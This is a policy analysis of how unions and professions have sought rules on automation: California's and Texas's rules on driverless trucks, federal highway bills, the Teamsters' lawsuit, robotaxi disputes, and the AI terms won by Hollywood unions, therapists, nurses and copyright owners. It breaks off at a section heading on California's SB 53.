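In California, companies may run autonomous vehicles on public roads only under rules set by the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A 2012 statute opened the roads to testing. In 2014 the DMV wrote rules for tests with a driver, and in 2018 it wrote rules for tests without one, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules barred vehicles over about 10,000 pounds, even from tests with a driver on board. No other state had such a ban, and California kept it partly because unions feared for drivers' jobs, according to DiFeliciantonio's *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (2026).

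Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that let autonomous vehicles of any size run with nobody aboard if they had insurance and a recording device and could obey traffic laws. The law also stopped cities from adding their own rules.

Suppose a state can change its law only if two legislative chambers and a governor agree, and each has an even chance of agreeing in any year. If their decisions are independent, the law has a one-in-eight chance of changing in a given year, and the average wait is eight years. That wait protects drivers in states that forbid driverless trucks and companies in states that permit them. In 2025 a Texas bill backed by the Teamsters would have required a human in heavy autonomous vehicles, but it failed. The legislature instead passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation for driverless commercial service.

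California's ban on driverless trucks was in the DMV's regulations, so the DMV, which answers to the governor, could lift it without a vote in the legislature.

### How Congress left heavy trucks out in 2017

The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on 6 September 2017. It would have allowed up to 100,000 self-driving cars a year and overridden some state rules, but it did not cover commercial vehicles. *Self-Driving Trucks Need to Gain Traction on Capitol Hill* (Cullen, 2017) reports that the Teamsters had lobbied hard that summer to keep trucks out. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, objected that the law should cover every kind of vehicle.

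A week later Teamsters leader Ken Hall told a Senate committee that workers should not be "guinea pigs for unproven technologies" (Teamsters, 2017). On 4 October the committee limited its own bill, the AV START Act, to vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less, after an attempt to include trucks failed (FleetOwner, *Effort to include trucks fails before Senate panel advances autonomous bill*, 2017). The trade magazine DC Velocity called the limit a victory for organised labour (*Senate committee caps weight limit on vehicles*).

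The union's victory had no direct legal effect, because the AV START Act, which left out trucks, never reached a vote of the full Senate. Including trucks would probably have made no legal difference either. The federal transport department kept its existing powers over automated trucks (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2017), and states like Texas could still allow them. The union gained an expectation that trucks needed their own bill, and more than eight years passed before a congressional committee approved one.

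### The 2026 highway bill

By then, some Republicans had taken up the drivers' cause. In a 2025 interview, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio called driverless vehicles bad policy, "especially around truck drivers" (reproduced in *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill*, Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also raised the threat to jobs.

In the House, by contrast, a Republican and a Democrat published a new draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would cover heavy trucks and override state limits on them (FreightWaves, *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*). On 22 May 2026, the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with the first federal framework for driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little,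 2026) describes the framework's main terms, but despite its title, only the committee had approved the bill.

The bill gives the transport department two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would have to show, through a documented argument called a safety case, that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. Drivers would get some protection:

- A human would have to ride along with hazardous loads that need warning placards, and in vehicles that mainly carry children.
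- Remote drivers would need the proper licence and would have to work in the United States, and hours spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal driving limit.
- Labour would have seats on a committee that would advise on, among other things, how many trucks one remote worker may look after.
- A grant programme would help train drivers and mechanics.

The bill does not include what the Teamsters want most, a requirement for a human in ordinary freight trucks. It also confirms that federal law overrides state rules on the safety of driverless commercial vehicles. Jacobin, which is hostile to the industry, reported in *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) that this would block states from setting safety standards for the trucks. The law firm Sidley was more cautious in *The BUILD America 250 Act*, expecting the bill to displace at least some state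 and local rules. A state law requiring a human operator for safety would be an obvious candidate.

The bill would also let a disabled truck use flashing beacons on its cab. Current rules instead require someone to place warning devices on the road, which makes a driverless service harder to run. Reason (2026) called this requirement a de facto ban on driverless trucks, which overstates its effect, since a company had already been hauling freight without drivers in Texas.

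The trucking industry is split over the bill, whereas taxi owners and hotels mostly faced their new competitors united. Large carriers would be among the best customers for driverless trucks, and Spear (2026), the head of their association, told the Senate that the association strongly supports the bill. An association of independent truckers objected that manufacturers would in effect certify themselves. *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (Marquette, 2026) quotes the group's spokesman as saying, "We don't really trust the AV manufacturers."

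By June the highway bill had stalled over road funding and a rail-safety amendment (Bloomberg Government, *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing*, 2026). Putting the truck rules in a bill that Congress has to pass eventually gave them a better chance, but it also tied them to unrelated disputes. In July, Transportation for America, a campaign group that dislikes the bill, predicted that it would not pass in this Congress (*Extend the IIJA for one more year and potentially more*, 2026). In early September the president signed a stopgap law that funds transport programmes until 11 December (Kimble, 2026). If Congress doesn't finish the highway bill before its term ends in January 2027, the truck provisions will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

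### California's human-operator bills

Since the DMV could lift California's ban on its own, the Teamsters tried to get the legislature to put one into law. AB 316, passed in 2023 with few votes against, would have required a trained human in every autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds. The DMV would have had to report on safety and jobs, in 2029 at the earliest, before legislators considered removing the requirement.

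Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said the DMV already had the authority it needed, and asked the state's labour agency to look at ways to soften the effect on jobs. The legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. The DMV published its first draft of rules for heavy trucks on 30 August that year, and Newsom vetoed AB 2286 about four weeks later. Legislators could have overridden either veto with two-thirds majorities, but California's legislature hasn't overridden a veto since around 1980.

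Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the sponsor of both bills, introduced a narrower one, AB 33, for the 2025–26 session. It would have required a human in autonomous vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. It had not become law when the Teamsters sued the state in August 2026. By then, Newsom had vetoed two such bills, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*.

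After losing at the DMV, the Teamsters said the legislature should decide on such a large change (Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations*). The union had good reason to prefer legislators, who had voted its way twice. Ride-hailing companies had turned to state legislatures to escape hostile cities, but driverless-truck companies did better with a governor and an agency. One difference is that truck companies had no riders to email legislators, while the Teamsters had members in many districts.

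### The April 2026 rules

According to its *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*, the California DMV held a public hearing and revised its draft rules twice before they received final approval on 28 April 2026. That was 20 months after the first draft.

A company must now test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to carry freight commercially. It must also submit a safety case. Only 100,000 miles of each testing stage have to be in California, so up to 400,000 can be driven elsewhere. Ten trucks that each cover 500 miles a day would drive 100,000 miles in 20 working days, although state reviews will take longer.

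The rules also bar driverless trucks from carrying hazardous goods, bulk liquids or oversized loads and from doing household moves. The trucks can't use local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as warehouses and terminals. The DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence is valid for remote operators, who could therefore work from abroad. The House bill would forbid remote operators of trucks from doing so.

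### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued the DMV and other state agencies in Alameda County on 5 August 2026. The union mainly argues that the DMV underestimated the regulation's effects and so avoided a detailed economic study. State law requires that study for a major regulation, defined as one with at least $50 million of costs or benefits in its first year.

The DMV put the cost of California's plans for autonomous trucks at $5.8 million. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs, or $576 million with indirect costs included, according to Riquelmy in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. The union's estimate is based on what companies would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. Its legal case therefore depends on driverless trucks bringing a lot of investment quickly, although its public argument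 is that they will remove jobs.

The DMV expects growth to be small and gradual at first. In *Organized labor takes aim at California's driverless truck rules*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, finds this convincing because companies must do so much testing before they can deploy. It adds that the union offers no evidence of material effects within a year. The testing rules do make large job losses in the first year very unlikely. But a company can spend heavily on testing without replacing any drivers, so the regulation could pass the $50 million threshold even if the DMV is right that nobody will lose a job that soon.

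R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit, but objects that the union wants the rules repealed and hasn't asked for the missing study. But Riquelmy reports that the union wants the court to declare the rules major, which would make the study mandatory. Repeal would still help drivers more, because it would restore the ban, and the DMV could lift it again only after finishing a study and a new rulemaking.

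Within days of the lawsuit, the DMV issued its first permits for heavy trucks to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, two developers of driverless trucks. Both companies' permits require a safety driver. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak was soon running a handful of trucks around its office in Mountain View. In late August the rules were still in force, and no court had ruled on whether the DMV had broken the law.

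If the union's lawsuit slows the companies until a friendlier governor takes office, that could help the union as much as winning in court. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Xavier Becerra, whom Engadget described in August as the likely next governor, promised to reverse the rules, according to the Teamsters (2026). Engadget notes that he took the drivers' side only after pressure from unions.

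### Did California's ban move the trucks to Texas?

Aurora began regular deliveries without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Weeks later, at a truck maker's request, it put an observer back in the cab, though the observer did not drive. It has since completed a 1,000-mile driverless run, Riquelmy reports, and plans more routes.

| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rule before the trucks were ready | Allowed from 2017 | Banned, including tests with a driver |
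| First regular long-distance driverless freight on public roads | Spring 2025 | None by August 2026 |
| What a company needs in 2026 | State authorisation for driverless commercial service | Permits for each of three stages |
| What opponents must do | Pass a law | Block or undo the DMV's rules |

The ban clearly moved some development, since companies couldn't test heavy trucks in California. Heavy Duty Trucking links the ban to Texas's rise as a centre for the technology. But no other state had such a ban, so the ban alone can't explain why so many companies chose Texas. Texas also has busy freight routes between large cities, long flat highways and little snow, and Aurora might have started there even without California's ban. The industry still sees the South as a top area for growth because of its rules, according to Trucking Dive.

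For drivers in California, the ban mostly postponed the competition. Companies sought permits within months of the change, and according to the complaint, Aurora is expected to expand into the state. In its first decade, the ban kept companies from testing in California but did little to protect the jobs of long-distance drivers, because no company ran a regular long-distance service without drivers until 2025. Gatik had begun driverless deliveries for Walmart in Arkansas in 2021, but those were short trips in box trucks. The ban began to delay competition for long-distance drivers only when Aurora started work in Texas, and that delay may last two or three years.

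A delay that short can still be worth having. If a driver would lose $15,000 a year once driverless trucks arrive, a two-year delay saves that driver about $28,000 in today's money, assuming a 5% rate of return. For a driver close to retirement, a few years could be enough to avoid the loss. But the ban couldn't stop the technology from improving elsewhere, and companies now return to California with far more evidence that their trucks work than they had when the ban began.

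### What the safety evidence can show

The Teamsters stress that driverless trucks can weigh 80,000 pounds, up to 16 times as much as a robotaxi, and travel at highway speeds. Moura (2026), in *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, told the California Assembly that large trucks make up a small share of registered vehicles but are involved in a significant proportion of the country's deadly crashes. Supporters of automation see the same fact as a reason to automate trucks, because software, unlike human drivers, doesn't get tired or drunk.

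The million test miles that California requires are too few to show that driverless trucks are no more deadly than human-driven ones. Large American trucks are involved in roughly 1.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a truck would have about a 98% chance of driving a million miles without a fatal crash, and a truck ten times as dangerous would still have about an 84% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless trucks are no more deadly would take about 170 million miles without a fatal crash.

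Regulators will therefore have to rely on safety cases, minor crashes and near misses. California now requires reports of sudden braking and of vehicles that stop and cannot continue. The state has more experience with driverless cars than with driverless trucks. The Assembly committee says that since 2021 companies have reported 218 injury crashes involving autonomous vehicles to the federal regulator, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Those figures come mainly from light vehicles, often on city streets, and are of little use for judging the safety of a loaded truck at 65 mph.

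Even so, a 2026 poll cited by the committee found that 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll was conducted for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group. The Teamsters cite another poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human on board. The safety argument gives drivers allies in Yandle's sense, but a strict federal standard that does nothing for jobs might satisfy those allies.

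The union's announcement of the lawsuit calls the trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods, which undercuts R Street's accusation that the union is using safety to conceal an argument about protecting workers.

### How many jobs are at risk

News reports of the lawsuit put the number of jobs at stake at either 200,000 or 400,000. The petition says driverless trucks could "eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California. A similar number of self-employed drivers of vehicles between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds "could also be impacted", according to the petition passage quoted in TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules*. Engadget added the two groups together and reported that around 400,000 people could lose their jobs.

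Adding the two figures treats drivers who could be affected as if they would all lose their work. The second group mostly drives smaller trucks, while Aurora and Kodiak are automating the largest ones. Even the 200,000 is better read as the number of people in the occupation than as a forecast of job losses. It includes drivers who work around ports and make local deliveries, jobs in which streets are crowded and somebody often has to handle the cargo.

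Independent national estimates are not much larger than the union's figure for one state. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in *Driverless?* (2018) that highway automation could displace about 294,000 long-distance drivers. He expected it to create some local jobs at either end of the highway, but warned that many could be worse paid. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) that 300,000 to 400,000 jobs were at risk. They rejected forecasts of two to three million because these counted drivers who do mostly local work and ignored tasks such as checking the truck and securing the load.

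Mohan and Vaishnav (2022) estimate in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States* that automation could affect up to 94% of long-haul drivers' hours if the trucks could work in all weather, but only about 10% if they stayed in southern states. These estimates don't account for how quickly companies would adopt the trucks. Long-haul firms replace many drivers every year, so they could cut some jobs by not replacing drivers who leave.

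Trucking companies say they struggle to find drivers. The owner of a firm at the Port of Oakland told ABC7 News in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* that finding and keeping drivers is usually a company's biggest problem. Low pay and long absences from home help cause this difficulty, and drivers could still be harmed if demand for them fell, even if there is a shortage at current wages.

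### Robotaxis in New York and Boston

Disputes over driverless taxis show the same effect of the default rule. New York State doesn't let companies carry passengers in cars without a driver, so opponents need only stop a new law. In August 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, got a city permit to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn with a specialist at the wheel. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance had opposed Waymo's arrival. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial service outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because the legislature didn't support it.

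Boston's debate began while Waymo was still mapping the streets. In 2025 city councillors proposed an ordinance requiring a study of the effects, including on jobs, before any service could start, and a human safety specialist in every autonomous car. A local branch of the Teamsters and a union of app drivers supported it.

Uber had entered cities such as New York and Boston without asking permission and then called on its riders for help. Waymo has no riders to call on in either city because it needs permission before it can carry passengers there. San Francisco could not block Waymo's expansion because the decision belonged to the state. After robotaxis had blocked traffic, the city's transport authority asked the state in January 2023 to refuse Waymo's request to expand commercial service across the city, but the state approved it that August. By September 2025 Waymo was carrying 1.37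 million passengers a month in California.

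## Occupations and copyright owners seeking rules on AI

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without needing anyone's permission. Writers, therapists and illustrators then faced a competitor already in use, much as taxi owners had after Uber arrived. The groups that have won rules since then mostly had existing rights or protections, such as a union contract, a professional licence or a copyright. Workers without these have had to ask legislators for new laws, as the Teamsters did over driverless trucks.

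### The writers' and actors' contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Pay from streaming was a major issue, but the union also wanted the studios to agree that only people could write scripts and outlines, and that AI could not supply the source material. According to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023), the studios refused and offered annual meetings about the technology instead.

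The agreement that ended the strike after 148 days lets studios use AI but removes much of the financial incentive to do so. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights*, nothing that AI produces counts as literary material, so a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay has to treat them as the first writer. If an original script costs $100,000 and a rewrite costs $40,000, a studio without this rule could save $60,000 by generating a draft and paying a writer only to rewrite it. Under the rule, it would have to pay the writer the full $100,000. According to LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, studios also can't require writers to use AI, though writers may use it if the studio agrees.

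Actors had a different problem, because AI could copy a particular person's face and voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) explains that the resulting contract generally requires a studio to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica or putting it in scenes the actor didn't perform. The studio must describe the planned use in reasonable detail and usually pay for the days the actor would have worked. If a scene would have taken an actor three days at $2,000 a day, the studio would owe $6,000.

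The 2023 contract offered much less protection against "synthetic performers", invented people who resemble no particular actor. A studio that used one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any", but it didn't need anyone's consent because it wasn't depicting a real person.

Both unions reached new four-year agreements in 2026 before their old contracts ran out. The writers' deal, which 90% of voting members approved in April, mainly rescued their health fund with at least $321 million in extra contributions. It kept the 2023 AI terms and added a requirement that companies tell the union when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment for writers, according to WGA (2026). The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the union's summary fairly light on AI.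 Writers may have thought the earlier terms were working, or they may have had little bargaining power left for AI after securing the health fund money.

Actors got more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists many changes, several of which close gaps in the 2023 terms. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary film footage without scanning the actor, so the new contract covers those replicas too. From July 2027, studios will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.

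Producers said they did not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the film. It has to add value compared with what a replica of a real actor could do. The union can take violations to arbitration, and damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, a producer who was caught every time would be no worse off than one who hired the actor, and a producer who sometimes escaped notice would save money.

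RedShark News (2026) reports that union leaders expect the clause to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. That is plausible but untested, since arbitrators will have to decide what "significant" means, and their first few rulings may matter more than the wording.

The 2026 agreement also protects the union's ability to strike. During a strike, studios may not use an actor's replica if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio might keep filming with replicas of striking actors. The Teamsters face the same danger from driverless trucks, which could keep running during a strike.

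These contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so they don't cover a start-up that generates films without union actors. Even the signatories have some freedom in new formats. If a major studio starts making many "micro-dramas", very short shows filmed for phones, the union can ask for talks about special terms, but if they don't reach agreement it can only publish recommendations. If companies outside Hollywood made much cheaper AI films, the unions would be in the same position as the taxi owners, with strict rules for their own industry and few for the newcomers.

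### State laws on AI therapists and nurses

Illinois used its licensing of therapists to restrict AI in therapy. The General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which took effect when it was signed on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and preparing notes, but they need the client's written consent if it works from a recorded session. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

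The legislature passed the law almost unanimously, partly in response to news reports of chatbots giving harmful advice, according to Holland & Knight (2025). IDFPR (2025), the state's licensing department, cited a chatbot that told a fictional former addict to take "a small hit of meth". It also credited the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members provide therapy, with helping to produce the law.

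Nevada had restricted AI in mental health treatment two months earlier. Other states followed in 2026, and nurses won narrower laws. The dates for the therapy laws come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | Date of law | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 24 June 2025 | AI using nursing titles |
| Washington | 9 March 2026 | AI using nursing titles or suggesting that it provides nursing services |
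| Tennessee | 1 April 2026 | Offering AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | 13 April 2026 | AI providing therapy |
| Colorado | 3 June 2026 | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | AI delivering mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Therapy without a licensed professional, and AI making therapeutic decisions on its own |

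Idaho also restricted chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, while Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the required disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Tech Policy Press reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) that laws on AI and professional licensing have drawn support from both parties.

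The nursing laws limit what a product can be called far more than what it can do. An Oregon hospital may still install software that sorts patients by urgency, provided it doesn't call the software a nurse. Dietz's *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (2025) records that the state's nurses' association supported the bill and that the House passed it 53 to 4. In Washington, hundreds of nurses registered their support, according to The Washington Nurse's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026).

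Nurses met more resistance when they asked for limits on the use of AI. An Illinois bill to stop AI from replacing nursing services went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, and Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) lists no later action. In California, hospitals, health plans and technology groups spent months fighting two bills sponsored by the nurses' union, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. Hospitals employ nurses and buy the software that might replace them, so they have the motive and the organisation to oppose such bills. Makers of therapy chatbots are mostly young companies with little presence in state capitols. That may explain why therapists won outright bans while nurses mainly won control over the word "nurse", though legislators may have found the chatbot stories more alarming.

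### Do these laws protect patients or therapists?

In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) wrote that the law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's mental health providers. In Yandle's terms, therapists are both the bootleggers and the Baptists, since they warn about the danger of chatbots and would also lose clients to them.

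An April 2025 study found that many general-purpose chatbots responded badly to prompts simulating mental health problems, according to *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots*. People in distress are also poorly placed to judge the advice they get. These were good reasons to worry about patients, but they support several possible rules, and Illinois chose one of the strictest.

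The Illinois law doesn't let a therapist supervise a chatbot that talks to clients. It also gives companies no way to prove that their products are safe, whereas California now gives driverless-truck companies one. A law concerned only with unqualified advice could allow both. Some of the evidence on therapy chatbots is favourable. In a randomised trial that Dartmouth researchers published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, people with depression who used a purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, reported an average fall of 51% in their symptoms. The researchers compared them with people on a waiting list and had staff monitor the conversations, so the trial can't show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist. But the waiting list is the relevant comparison for people who can't get a therapist, and Seigel, in *AI Use in Mental Health*, points to the well-known shortage of mental health providers in the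 United States.

The law's exceptions can be read either way. Clergy and people with personal experience of mental illness can still offer support without a licence, so legislators were willing to let unlicensed people help. But those services don't claim to be clinical treatment, and the law also exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

The safety argument justifies a rule against chatbots that pose as therapists, and probably a ban on untested ones. It doesn't justify banning a supervised product with good trial results, and that part of the law mainly helps therapists. If states loosen the bans as better trials come in, it will look more likely that the bans were meant to protect the public.

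### Legal advice

New York legislators have considered a bill that goes beyond therapy and nursing. Senate Bill S7263 would let people sue the owner of a chatbot that harms them by giving advice reserved for licensed professionals, including lawyers. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) argues that software should be held to the same standard as a person who pretends to be a doctor.

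The New York bill covers more than deception, which a clear notice would mostly solve. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the bill would restrict "substantive" advice that only a licensed person may give, and that telling users they are talking to software would be no defence. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. For example, a tenant's question about whether a landlord can keep a deposit might fall on either side. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

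A California law signed in September 2026 forbids lawyers to hand core work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement, entirely to AI. It keeps a lawyer involved in work that clients pay lawyers for, but it doesn't stop people from asking a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer.

### Copyright owners and the price of training data

Copyright owners could sue without a new law, because copying a work without permission was already illegal unless an exception applied. In the United States, AI companies rely on the fair use exception, which depends partly on how much the new use transforms the original and harms its market. Authors, artists and news publishers began suing in 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December.

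The largest settlement followed a mixed ruling. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training an AI model on books was fair use, as was buying and scanning print books for that purpose, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

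The settlement paid authors and publishers for piracy and did not set a price for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could have trained lawfully by buying one copy of each book for perhaps $20, or less than $10 million in all. The settlement also gave authors no say over future training on lawfully bought copies. Suing as a class, however, offered a way around Olson's free-rider problem. Lawyers who expected a share of the payment organised the case, and hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers could benefit without contributing anything beforehand.

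Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought AI could flood the market with competing books, and that this might often defeat a fair-use defence. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Their disagreement resembles the one over taxis. If Chhabria is right, income lost to a new competitor can itself be a legal harm, and copyright could protect writers from competition as well as from copying. Earlier, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of a company that had used legal summaries to build a rival research tool, a much more direct form of competition.

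Record companies won more control than authors did. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both services the next month. Udio agreed to build a licensed service in which users' songs stay on the platform, and Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Besides any payment, these deals limit what the products do. Three companies own much of the world's recorded music, so each could negotiate for itself, and an AI music service is less attractive without their catalogues.

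News and book publishers have mostly sold AI companies access to their work. In May 2024, News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Later that year, HarperCollins asked its authors whether they would let Microsoft train AI on their books for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher.

Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts their writers produce, so the studio gets the money when a film is licensed for AI training. In 2023 the writers' union reserved the right to argue that training on writers' scripts was unlawful. The 2026 contracts give writers and actors notice of such licences and a chance to discuss payment, but no guaranteed share.

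### Workers without a licence or a strong union

Few of the workers most exposed to AI have a union contract they could expand to cover it. *Generative AI, the American Worker, and the Future of Work* (2024), by Kinder and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, compared union membership across industries with exposure to AI, using OpenAI's estimates of how many of each occupation's tasks AI could speed up. It found that AI could affect at least half the tasks of over 30% of American workers, and that the most exposed industries tended to have few union members. Union membership that year was 5.9% in the private sector and under 2% in finance and in professional and technical services, according to federal figures.

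This comparison shows where workers lack a union, but not whether a union would have won them anything. Exposure to AI also may not lead to job loss, since a tool that speeds up half of someone's tasks might raise demand for their work. Still, the comparison fits what happened in Hollywood, where unions that had existed for decades won terms on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release.

Three artists sued Stability AI and other image-generator companies in January 2023, and in August 2024 a federal judge let their main copyright claims go ahead. When the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. About 800 people responded, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to do so. The society has asked for consent and payment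 when companies train AI on members' work. Commercial translators have a weaker claim than illustrators because clients often own the translations and can put them into an AI system without asking.

Customer-service staff have had some help from the Communications Workers of America, a union with many call-centre members. Along with SAG-AFTRA, the Teamsters and the nurses, it sponsored some of the nine AI bills that Californian unions pushed in 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders said the bills would affect their support for Governor Newsom if he ran for president. Newsom signed seven by the 30 September deadline and vetoed two that would have protected healthcare workers.

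*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes new laws that bar employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone and require them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. The laws also ban employers from putting surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. None of these rules stops a company from replacing its staff with AI. A manager who reviews the decision can still dismiss an entire call centre because a chatbot is cheaper.

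Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on AI and dismissals in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even harmless tools, according to HR Dive. His presidential hopes may explain why he later signed one, and the unions wanted him to keep those hopes in mind. The bill he signed may also have answered some of his objections, which would make it as much a compromise as a concession. He made no such concession on driverless trucks, where his own agency's rules stayed in force.

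Nicolle Pillion, a worker Johnson interviewed, answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. Complaints like hers are about how employers use AI to manage people, and the new laws deal with that better than they deal with AI replacing workers.

Junior programmers have obtained almost no rules on AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers held up much better. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably account for some of the fall.

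Young programmers would be hard to organise even if AI caused the entire fall in their employment. When a firm adopts AI and hires fewer beginners, the losers are graduates who never got the job. They have no employer to strike against and no shared workplace, and many will find other work within a year or two. Experienced programmers who have jobs may be earning more with the new tools. California's disclosure rule for mass layoffs won't help either, because these firms are cutting recruitment without laying anyone off.

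## National AI politics and the coalitions that could form

A federal law could override state laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy and California's rules on automated dismissals. AI companies and the Trump administration have sought such a law since 2025, much as Uber and Lyft asked states to override city rules, but with less success. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts over the past year were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

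### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept enforcing theirs. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' voices. She then abandoned it, saying it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Tennessee, home to Nashville's music industry, had already passed a law against AI copies of singers' voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

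That margin exaggerates the support for state AI laws. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the provision was going to fail, and even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it. By November Republicans were trying again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass (Quinlan, 2025). The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats, voted to oppose any such language, pointing out that 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures that year. The final bill did not include that language.

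### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

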